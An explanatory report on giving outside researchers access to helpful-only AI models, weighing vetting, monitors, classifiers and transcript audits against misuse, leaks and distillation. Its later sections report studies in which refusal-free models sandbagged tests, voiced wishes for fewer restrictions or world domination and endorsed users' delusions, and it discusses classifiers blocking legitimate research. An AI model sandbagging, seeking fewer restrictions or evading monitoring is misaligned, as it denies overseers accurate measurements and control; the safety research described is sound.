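# Helpful-only model access for outside researchers: how vetting, monitoring and transcript audits limit misuse

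## What a helpful-only model is, and the proposal to share it

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI chat model that its developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the public version declines, while the helpful-only version tries to answer. Developers make helpful-only versions largely for testing, because a refusal gives little evidence of whether the model could have answered. Outside researchers want them for the same reason, but companies have mostly kept them in-house because anyone with access could ask the same questions to do harm with the answers.

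The dispute over sharing is about whether a developer can select and monitor outside users carefully enough to make up for the missing refusals. That depends partly on which part of the system produces the refusals.

### Where refusals come from

A chat model's training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists typical sources of this text: public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper.

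Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes it on example conversations, then scores answers the model writes and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Refusal training is part of the same process. Some of the example conversations pair a harmful request with a refusal, and answers that help with harm get low scores. Researchers call the usual target "helpful, honest and harmless". *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an early appeal to companies to share more with outsiders, defines a "helpful-only" model in a footnote as one the developer has trained for helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

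Leaving out harmlessness training does not always stop a model from refusing, though. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from two research fellowship programmes, fine-tuned several open base models on nothing but harmless mathematics transcripts. The resulting models followed instructions on other subjects too, but some of them often refused harmful requests, probably because the pretraining text contains many examples of assistants declining requests. The study therefore uses a stricter definition, in which a helpful-only model is one trained to comply with every request, however harmful. Its basic method starts with a finished model that refuses and trains the refusals away, using examples of compliance with harmful prompts and some mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

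Models labeled helpful-only vary in their behavior. The helpful-only version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts. Most of the existing helpful-only models in the study also kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) told them to refuse. A developer therefore cannot rely on a system prompt to restore some refusals in a helpful-only model it shares. Models that the researchers had also trained on a written description of a helpful-only character followed such prompts better, so the problem may come from crude training methods rather than from helpful-only models as such.

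### What classifiers add

Refusal training changes the model's weights. A classifier is a separate AI system that runs alongside the model on the developer's servers and scores requests or answers for signs of misuse. The developer can set it to block an exchange, pass the request to another model, or flag the exchange for someone to review. "Safeguards" means refusal training, classifiers, and anything else that stops a model from helping with misuse.

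Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, relied heavily on the outer layer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and the company admitted that it had set the safeguards conservatively enough to catch some harmless requests.

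A developer can turn a classifier off for one customer, such as an outside researcher, and leave it on for everyone else, while all of them use the same weights. It can also stop a classifier from blocking but keep it reading and flagging usage. Any automated system that reads usage to detect misuse is a monitor, whether or not it blocks anything. To remove refusals reliably, however, the developer has to train and run a second set of weights.

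### Four versions that are easy to confuse

| Version | Follows instructions reliably | Refusal training | Blocking classifiers | Likely result of a dangerous request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | None | Developer's choice | A continuation of the text, which may or may not contain an answer |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | None, or trained away | Developer's choice | An attempt to help |
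| Refusing model with classifiers off | Yes | Yes | Off | Usually a refusal by the model itself; help with borderline requests |
| Public model | Yes | Yes | On | A refusal, a block, or an answer from a weaker model |

Base models and helpful-only models both lack refusal training, yet companies have treated them very differently. In the comments under *Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 essay on the gap between what company staff and outsiders can use, one participant recalled that OpenAI gave outsiders free access to the base version of GPT-4 around 2023. Most had little interest in it, the commenter said, because it was much less useful than the finished assistant. The commenter added that companies do not hand out helpful-only models freely. This is one person's recollection, though another commenter shared it, and it fits the risks to the companies. A helpful-only model is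 as useful as the finished product and does not refuse, while a base model is hard for anyone to get work out of.

Readers are most likely to mistake Anthropic's Mythos models for helpful-only models, because people outside the company sometimes describe them as the version without safeguards. The system card states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the same of the November 2026 versions. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Because the weights are the same, Mythos has all of Fable's refusal training. Consistent with this, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests in tests about as often as other recent Claude models did. Mythos belongs in the third row of the table, though Anthropic loosens only particular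 classifiers for particular users and does not switch everything off.

The system card uses nearly the same phrase for two different models. Its summary gives Mythos 5.1 "more permissive safeguards", but a later passage describes the model as having "no safeguards". A few lines before that passage, the card describes a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and "does not include any safeguards". The two cannot be the same model, because Anthropic elsewhere reports testing a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns. "No safeguards" probably means that Mythos has no classifiers and that the helpful-only version has no refusal training either, but the card never states this. It does disclose that outside evaluators test versions "with harmlessness training, without it, or both", so some outsiders evidently work with a model that has had no refusal training.

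The term "railfree" is even less clear. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures dangerous abilities in AI systems, reported that OpenAI had given it the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which it did not define. The contrast with "final checkpoint" hints that the railfree version has different weights, which would make it something like a helpful-only model. But in the comments under *Model access for third-parties*, a member of METR's staff used "railfree access" when discussing access to Fable without its classifiers for AI research. There, the term seems to mean a model that is still trained to refuse but runs without classifiers. The public documents do not show which meaning applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference may matter little for the software tasks in METR's report, since few of them would provoke a refusal, but it could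 decide the result of a test of biological or chemical knowledge.

### Kokotajlo's proposal

The idea of giving such access to thousands of people, rather than only a few contracted evaluators, grew out of an argument about secrecy. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected the first company to build one to keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thought the most likely outcome was that the system would be misaligned, meaning its goals would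 differ from those its makers intended, and that the people in charge of it would believe it was safe.

Kokotajlo had once thought openness dangerous because it would intensify the race between companies. He changed his mind after concluding that they were racing about as hard as they could anyway. He now wanted a compromise between publishing a model's weights and telling nobody, in which scientists could study the newest models and criticise the company's safety argument, "and yet terrorists don't have access to the weights". He suggested commitments that companies could adopt or governments could require, including access for "at least ten thousand external researchers" to every model still in use inside the company. The researchers would use it for alignment research and for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. They would send requests through an API, a connection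 to a model running on the developer's own servers, and their access would be "heavily monitored of course". The developer could monitor it because every request and answer would pass through those servers. Kokotajlo expected ten to a thousand times more brainpower to go into examining the models and the safety arguments. He wrote that he was less sure of any particular policy than of the diagnosis behind it.

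The post never mentions helpful-only models. Taken literally, "all models that we are still using internally" would include them, because companies run them in their own evaluations. A commenter raised the subject as an objection.

That commenter first objected that published metrics and wide access would leak enough to speed up rival companies. The commenter then asked how Kokotajlo expected to deal with misuse, or whether he would "just eat the risk". The commenter did not find it reassuring that AI companies were not sharing helpful-only models with academics, and asked why companies that would not trust professors with those models would open their newest internal systems to ten thousand people. The record supports the premise that companies were not sharing these models. *AI labs can boost external safety research* had reviewed what six companies offered outside researchers and listed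 helpful-only access for none of them. More than a year after the exchange, *Model access for third-parties* still found that companies had not been "obliging" about providing it.

One respondent in the thread said the plan already addressed the problem, because developers would monitor use with tools like constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic trains from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The respondent added that limiting access to ten thousand researchers would by itself remove much of the risk, and doubted that misuse at this scale was a serious concern outside biology and, perhaps, help to competitors, given how little text each person could generate.

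The objector conceded having overlooked that the particular problem with sharing helpful-only models is the difficulty of telling whether a user's activity is malicious. The objector also agreed that "great monitoring" is possible, especially if each researcher gets a fairly small number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and humans, with AI assistance, audit about 0.1% of transcripts (the stored records of sessions).

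The commenter was probably withdrawing the precedent, though the comment could also be read as endorsing the sharing of helpful-only models under those conditions. Someone doing ordinary alignment research on an internal model seldom has reason to ask for a pathogen protocol, so a monitor can catch such a request. Someone measuring dangerous abilities with a helpful-only model makes such requests routinely, and their transcripts look much like those of a malicious user. On the first reading, the companies' reluctance to share helpful-only models is weak evidence about Kokotajlo's wider plan, but the agreement about monitoring does not automatically extend to helpful-only models either. Nobody in the thread discussed this further.

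Another commenter objected that any such programme creates a caste that can use the technology more or less with impunity and that picks its own successors by arbitrary criteria. Monitoring could limit the impunity, but it doesn't affect who gets access.

### From application to audit

A working scheme would begin with an application. Suppose a biosecurity group at a university wants to measure how much a new model could help a novice in the laboratory. The group tells the developer who its members are, where they work and what they plan to ask. The developer vets the group by checking its members' identities, their institution and whether the project needs a model that does not refuse. It then decides which safeguards to lift and in which domains, since a biosecurity group does not need help breaking into computer networks. Trusted access programmes, which lift some safeguards for vetted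 users, already work roughly this way, though for models like Mythos and not for helpful-only ones. A contract sets out the permitted uses, who may hold the access keys, what the group may publish and what happens if the terms are breached.

The group then receives its keys and a token allowance, which caps how much anyone could extract before the developer notices. A monitor scores the group's exchanges with the model as they happen. Because the group's legitimate work consists of dangerous questions, the monitor will flag many of these exchanges. A flag means only that a transcript may contain misuse, so someone has to read it. This is possible only if the developer keeps transcripts, and many researchers with confidential work would prefer that it didn't. Some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer does not store their requests and answers, so there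 are no transcripts to audit later.

The auditors read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest, so that the developer can learn what the monitor has missed. They compare these with the project the group described. If a researcher who applied to test laboratory troubleshooting has spent a week on methods of dispersal, the auditors can ask why, suspend the keys or call the authorities. An audit happens after the model has answered, so it can cut short a long misuse project or deter the next one, but the researcher will already have any dangerous answer the model gave.

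## What researchers can learn from a model that does not refuse

Vetting, monitoring and audits cost money, and some risk remains even when they work well. That expense and risk are justified only if outside researchers can learn things from a helpful-only model that they could not learn from an ordinary one. Some research does need a helpful-only model, but much of the work that researchers say refusals are blocking needs only something less dangerous. A helpful-only model also has faults of its own as a research subject.

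### Measuring what a model could do

An evaluator judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon has to find the most the model can do, because a determined user may get past its refusals. Tests usually score a refusal as a failure, so the result is roughly the share of questions the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. The evaluator can't work out either share from the result alone.

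Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured knowledge and compliance separately in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They tested five models from Meta's Llama 3 family, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion weights that anyone can download. To measure knowledge, they used mostly harmless multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. They took whichever letter from A to D the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not hide its knowledge. To measure compliance, they gave each model 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and used a grading model to judge whether it had complied.

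They then removed the refusals in two ways and ran both tests again. In one, they fine-tuned the model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The other, refusal ablation, involves no training. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, found the direction in which the two differed, and edited the weights so the model could no longer produce activity along that direction.

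Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance and call the result "effective dangerous capabilities". For most of the original models this figure stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, while for the altered models it grew with size. An evaluator with access only to the refusing versions would have missed this growth.

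The trend is more reliable than the absolute values. The measure does not correct for guessing, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score 0.25 on four-option questions. The researchers also note that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones, which would make their figures too high.

Anthropic had the same problem with Mythos 5.1. Expert red teaming, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known biological weapons were all "prone to refusal-based underperformance", so the company took several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. On two long virology tasks, the reported scores were 0.81 and 0.87. The company treats anything above 0.80 as notable, so a few refusals could have pushed the first score below that threshold.

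A test of influence campaigns shows the difference between inability and refusal more clearly. In it, a model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, for example to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. The fully trained models refused, so testing only them would have given no reason to think one more dangerous than another. In the voting scenario, the helpful-only versions scored 18.5 out of 32 (Claude Sonnet 5), 23.5 (Claude Opus 5) and 29.5 (Mythos 5.1). Anthropic still called it inconclusive whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the higher of its two risk tiers, because the score was near the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

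### Finding out which safeguard is responsible

A public model's refusal may come from its training or from a classifier. To learn what would happen if one of these safeguards failed, a researcher has to compare versions of the model that differ only in that safeguard. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow this comparison for classifiers because they have the same weights.

Anthropic ran both Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 trials, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990. Anthropic puts the standard error of each score at 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice the standard error of the difference. The classifiers probably lower Fable 5.1's score, but the true reduction could be anywhere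 from almost nothing to about ten points.

The likely cause is the switch to a weaker model when a classifier fires. Digital Applied (2026) reviewed the system card for the previous versions and reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials hit a safety refusal and continued with Claude Opus 4.8, and that this explained why Fable 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5. The benchmark consists of ordinary technical work, so the gap reflects performance that legitimate users lose because of classifiers. It doesn't measure the effect of refusal training, because both versions have it. To measure that effect, a researcher would also need the helpful-only version.

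The switching also makes results harder to interpret, because one score may cover two models. Anthropic gives an example from tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Because the company now requires outside evaluators to leave its blocking classifiers on, Opus 4.8 finished about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs and 23% of all its runs. This made no difference to the results, as attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 finished and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 finished. Evaluators can check this only if they know which model finished each run.

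For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers and recommended that companies offer "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or fine-tuning. They cite Wei and colleagues, who were measuring the effect of training models to follow instructions but left out a comparison between two sets of OpenAI models because they could not establish that this training was the only difference. A refusing model and its helpful-only counterpart would make such a family.

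In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe experiments done inside OpenAI on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to behave badly in general after training on one narrow kind of bad behavior. For example, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. To find out whether safety training affects this tendency, they repeated the experiments on a helpful-only GPT-4o. Both versions became misaligned to a similar degree.

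Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a helpful-only version of it with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. The grader rewarded bad advice, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the other. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers. Safety training may therefore protect against misalignment from reinforcement learning but not from training on answers supplied to the model. The comparison was imperfect, though, because the helpful-only o3-mini still refused in some domains. To run this experiment on OpenAI's models, an outsider would have needed access to the helpful-only versions and permission to train them further.

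### Building test cases for alignment research

Alignment researchers need examples of bad behavior to test their methods on. They may want messages from a simulated malicious user who keeps rephrasing a request, or a system prompt that instructs the model to deceive people. A model that refuses harmful requests may decline to write these, or may write weak versions.

Anthropic uses a helpful-only model in its automated behavioral audit, where one AI system, the investigator, sets up situations and tries to draw bad behavior out of another. The company starts from about 2,100 written instructions and runs most of the scenarios twice, once with a helpful-only investigator and once with a different one. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* suggests also using helpful-only models to train new models with different values, because a model with ordinary safety training might resist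 the work.

In both cases researchers use the helpful-only model to study another model, so the helpful-only model does not always have to be the newest or strongest available. Dombrowski and colleagues generated their 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. An investigator model that has to outwit a frontier model probably needs to be stronger than that.

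### Studying a model and working with one

Most of the complaints that researchers made about refusals in 2026 concerned models they wanted to work with, not models they wanted to study. A commenter on the July 2026 essay about outsiders' access explained that people who study a model need to fine-tune it, inspect its internal activity or write the opening of its reply, while people who use one as a research assistant mainly need the strongest model available, without interruptions. The essay was mostly about people who use models as research assistants, and its author had not seen outside safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work.

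In the replies, one researcher wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for their group's control work, which develops ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do, even with Opus 4.8. A researcher at Forethought, which studies the strategic consequences of AI, said that Fable had blocked their work "reasonably often" over about five days, although the work was reviewing documents and thinking through arguments. The researcher suspected the biology safeguards in some of these cases, but not all. A member of METR's staff said that having to work under Fable's safeguards all the time would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well models do AI research. According to another comment, Apollo Research, also an evaluator, had no access to Fable without its strict classifiers for such work.

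One commenter called Fable unusable for anything involving pretraining, even with toy models. Another replied that they had spent about two million tokens on small models and an unusual architecture without a single block, while taking care to phrase requests neutrally. The first commenter then searched for examples of blocks and found fewer than they remembered. Those came from a long conversation begun with a different model, so something earlier in it may have set off the classifier. A third person tried to provoke a block by asking about alternative architectures. They succeeded only when the model began writing about spiking neural networks, a design modelled on the brain, which the classifier may have flagged as biology.

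The first commenter had also stopped using Fable for this kind of work because they feared it would quietly give worse answers instead of refusing. For a researcher, that would be worse than a refusal, because a spoiled result looks like a valid one. Two days after the Fable 5 system card came out, Anthropic added a changelog that refers to the "initial version" of its safeguards on frontier model development, which suggests that the company soon revised them.

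These few comments come from people who chose to speak up, so they show that the safeguards interrupted legitimate research but not how often. Nearly all of them are about classifiers, and a developer could address most of the complaints by giving vetted researchers something like Mythos, with the relevant classifiers off and the refusal training intact. Control work may be an exception, since it can involve asking a model to attempt an attack. The main reasons to share helpful-only models are therefore to measure dangerous abilities and to run experiments on safety training itself.

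### What cheaper substitutes can replace

Open-weight models with the refusals removed are the nearest substitute for helpful-only access. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the FAR.AI team's 2025 summary of its study, describes its altered Llama models as "helpful-only". Researchers can make, inspect and retrain such models without asking anyone, and doing so adds little risk because malicious users can already do the same. These models may be enough for studying how refusals work or whether a monitor can catch some type of misuse.

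Open-weight models with their refusals removed are a limited substitute for helpful-only access. Fine-tuning away the refusals generally lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation barely lowered quality, but Dombrowski and colleagues could not apply it to the 405-billion-weight model on their machine, which had eight high-end graphics chips. They also had to write separate code to fine-tune a compressed version of that model. More importantly, testing an open-weight model can't establish what a particular closed model can do.

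The gap between open and closed models mattered a great deal in 2023. Seven of the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all based mainly at universities, said that access could decide whether they took on a project. One recalled studying behavior that small models did not show, for which the best downloadable models were "maybe borderline viable". Another wondered whether it was worth studying how models keep track of variables when open models struggled to do it. Open-weight models now handle such tasks easily, so those projects would no longer need a closed model. The problem returns whenever an ability appears first in closed models, and evaluators of dangerous abilities care most about those cases.

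Public models can sometimes substitute for helpful-only ones. Bucknall and Trager found that sending prompts and reading the answers was enough for many evaluations. An evaluator can ask harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, as the FAR.AI team did. If the developer reveals the probabilities of possible answers, the evaluator may still be able to see the model's choice on a multiple-choice test when it refuses. These methods do not work for long tasks, such as designing a full laboratory procedure, because the model has to produce the dangerous content for anyone to grade it. A researcher could try to trick the public model into complying, but if the attempt failed, they still would not know whether the model was unable to do the task or had refused.

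Older helpful-only models carry less risk because they are less capable, and companies have been somewhat more willing to let people use them. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a paper by fellowship researchers, tested helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all weaker than Anthropic's best models in 2026. How well an old model substitutes for a new one depends on the ability being studied. In the voting scenario of the influence test, the helpful-only Mythos 5 scored 24.0, against 29.5 for Mythos 5.1, which came out less than three months later. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the two scored almost the same, 0.59 and 0.58, and biologists who had tried both rated the newer model's help as equal or lower. A developer would have to test the new model to learn this, but could then reasonably offer outsiders the older one for biology.

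### What else changes when the refusals go

Training a model to comply with harmful requests can change how it handles harmless ones. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* covers the three Claude models and two altered versions of Qwen, an open-weight family from China. One of the Qwen versions, Jinx, was often egregiously misaligned. It recommended crimes when asked ordinary questions and said it wanted world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 misbehaved more rarely and more mildly, mostly by saying it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users more. Most of the five models agreed with users who described delusions. Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given.

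The training methods behind most helpful-only models are not public, so the researchers trained the refusals out of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models themselves. These models became somewhat misaligned, and generally more so as training went on. The researchers also trained control models, replacing the examples of harmful compliance with the same amount of harmless material. The control models still refused most harmful requests and did not become egregiously misaligned, so the misalignment probably came from the examples of compliance rather than from fine-tuning itself.

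The side effects of removing refusals depend on the method. The models also trained on a helpful-only character were less misaligned and expressed less regret, though they still often agreed with delusions. A commenter on *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* who had spent a week on similar experiments found that refusal ablation left a model's other tendencies alone but did not remove every refusal. Fine-tuning produced fuller compliance but also some misalignment. At OpenAI, the helpful-only GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues used scored 7% on their misalignment test before any further training, because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, rather than general misalignment. Its makers had filtered refusals out of its training data and then rewarded it for answering every query, instead of training refusals away from a finished model.

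One side effect is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, which directly threatens the measurement of dangerous abilities. The fellowship researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, a goal to pursue, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with the goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version, which often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise. Some of the models with a trained helpful-only character also sandbagged more, occasionally even without an assigned goal. The character training that reduced misalignment could therefore make capability scores less reliable, at least when it included synthetic documents about the character, as it did in these models.

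Removing refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic mostly used the helpful-only snapshot. They found it made overoptimistic plans and gave figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the finished model but thought they might be worse in the helpful-only one. If so, the experts' ratings understate what a malicious user could get from the finished model after defeating its safeguards.

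Findings about knowledge should carry over to the deployed model better than findings about character. In the Llama study, removing refusals hardly changed accuracy. But if a helpful-only model's output expresses a wish for fewer restrictions, that may come from the training that removed its refusals, which the deployed model never had. A researcher can check whether this training damaged the model's abilities by giving both versions harmless tasks from the same field as the dangerous ones. If the helpful-only version does worse, its score on the dangerous tasks is better read as a minimum. Outside researchers would also need to know how the developer made the model they receive. The fellowship researchers found that misalignment varied drastically from one helpful-only model to another, and they could not work out why without the training details.

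## How much harm a limited group of researchers could do

Sharing a helpful-only model could cause harm even if every researcher in the programme were honest, because someone else could steal an account or read a leaked transcript. Limiting the number of researchers reduces some of these risks much more than others.

### Routes to harm

The most obvious danger is a researcher who joins with bad intentions or develops them later. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an extreme case. It gives the example of an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model in a cyberattack, but cites no instance of this happening. An evaluator who can examine the classifiers could also tell others how to get around them, which would help attackers misuse the public model long after the evaluator's access had ended.

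An outsider could instead take over an honest researcher's account by stealing or buying the access key. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* suggested that organisations might want to hide whether they have special access, since known holders become targets for hackers and spies. Another did not think this risk outweighed the value of evaluators being open about their access, though they saw a stronger case for secrecy in cybersecurity. A programme with thousands of members could hardly keep its membership secret.

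Researchers could also leak dangerous material by accident. They might publish a dataset of prompts and answers without noticing that some of the answers are dangerous, or keep transcripts on a server that someone breaks into. Any number of malicious people could then get the material, so the harm doesn't depend on how many of them are in the programme.

The last route is distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and it worries that the makers could release the copies without safeguards. Evaluators can also give away commercial secrets in other ways. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can partly work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and that those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how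 from one to another.

### The Mythos Preview leak

The best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted model involved Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to it so that they could strengthen their defences before such models became widely available. A handful of people in a private online forum got in on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member worked for Anthropic as an outside contractor. The group used this person's access and guessed where the model was, drawing on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web reported that they apparently guessed the web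 address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models.

The group used Mythos regularly, though not for cyberattacks. It still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, up to three weeks after getting in. Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems, which suggests it had not on its own detected the group.

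David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". The incident is no evidence for his further inference that China must already have the model, but it does suggest that a short list of approved organisations can give many people access, and that any of them can let in others.

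Mythos Preview was not a helpful-only model. The group's forum existed to gather information about unreleased models, so its members may only have been curious, but people with worse intentions could have gained access the same way.

### A formula for expected harm

These risks can be put into a rough formula:

*expected harm = number of users × share who are malicious × chance that each succeeds before being stopped × harm beyond what they could do without this access*

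A hypothetical programme has 10,000 researchers, the minimum that Kokotajlo proposed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Each researcher produces 1,000 transcripts a month, for a total of 10 million. Ten of the researchers misuse the model, and each of them produces 100 harmful transcripts a month. That makes 1,000 harmful transcripts a month, or one in 10,000. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates.

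**The number of users** is the easiest term to control, and limiting it greatly reduces misuse. If the same 0.1% of users were malicious in a public service with 100 million users, there would be 100,000 misusers instead of ten. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, discussing tools that let outsiders fine-tune models, argued that the actual risk need not rise much if outsiders were, say, a fifth as numerous as the employees with access. Ten thousand outsiders would meet that condition only at a company where at least 50,000 employees had access. The number of people with access can also exceed the number of approved researchers, as the Mythos leak showed.

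Nobody knows what share of these researchers are malicious, and a good record so far would not settle it. Suppose 3,000 people had used a restricted model and none had misused it. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit for the true share, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of people observed. That is 0.1%, or ten misusers among 10,000 people. The record is also evidence only if someone would have noticed the misuse. Vetting should lower the share, but people who want a model that doesn't refuse have more reason than others to apply.

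A misuser's chance of succeeding depends on their skill, how long the project takes and how quickly the developer reacts. If each of the ten misusers has a 10% chance, one succeeds on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If safeguards cut each person's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 10%.

**Added harm** is the harm a misuser does with the model beyond what they could have done without it. It is zero if they could have got the same help from a search engine, a public model or a downloaded one, however alarming the transcript looks. Added harm varies enormously between fields, so a developer has to apply the formula to each field separately. A single average would hide a small chance of a catastrophe among many minor abuses.

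If the last three terms could each be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, the result could be anywhere from a thousandth of the best estimate to a thousand times it. A developer therefore can't use the formula to show that a programme is safe, but can use it to compare precautions. For example, halving the number of users reduces the estimated harm as much as halving each misuser's chance of success, but one may hinder the research much less than the other. Accidental leaks need a separate calculation because they can do harm even if no user is malicious.

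### How much use an attack needs

Someone who replied to Kokotajlo's post played down the risk of misuse, except in biology and perhaps in helping competitors, because each person could generate so little text. That argument works only if attacks take a lot of text.

A cyberattack may take little time or money. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The testers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model used them to write working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

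In the hypothetical programme, a misuser who spread $1,000 of use evenly over 100 transcripts would spend $10 on each. At the price Anthropic set for Mythos 5 in June 2026, $10 buys about 200,000 tokens of output. A different model would need a different amount, but a usage cap low enough to prevent this kind of misuse would probably also stop researchers from testing a model on long tasks.

Some of the damage from a cyberattack is reversible. Software makers can fix the flaw once they know about it, and victims with good backups can restore their systems. But victims can't make stolen data secret again, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid can injure or kill people. The model's developer also has little time to step in if an exploit takes only half an hour to write.

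There is no public estimate of how much help from a model a biological attack would take. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that in Anthropic's tests Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", but not how much use this would take. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* lists expertise and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by working in a laboratory, as historical barriers to such attacks. A model could lower these barriers by answering questions each time an experiment failed. A hundred transcripts would hold a lot of troubleshooting, so limiting the amount of text gives little protection here either.

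There is more time to stop misuse in biology than in cybersecurity. The misuser would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, probably for weeks or months, during which the developer could alert the authorities. Police could then seize cultures and equipment, although the misuser would keep any knowledge gained. A contagious pathogen may be impossible to recall once released, so even a very small chance of success matters a great deal. If an attack would kill a million people, raising its probability by one in 100,000 adds ten expected deaths.

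Distillation needs far more text. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 describes the distillation attempts the company has found as large-scale but gives no volumes. If, again hypothetically, each of the 1,000 harmful transcripts contained 10,000 tokens of output, they would total 10 million tokens. Anyone could buy that much output from the public Fable 5 for $500 at its launch price. Fable's classifiers send suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, but they would have trouble recognising distillation in so small a purchase if the questions looked ordinary.

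The 51 examples that removed the Llama models' refusals only gave access to knowledge those models already had. Copying a broad new ability should take many more examples.

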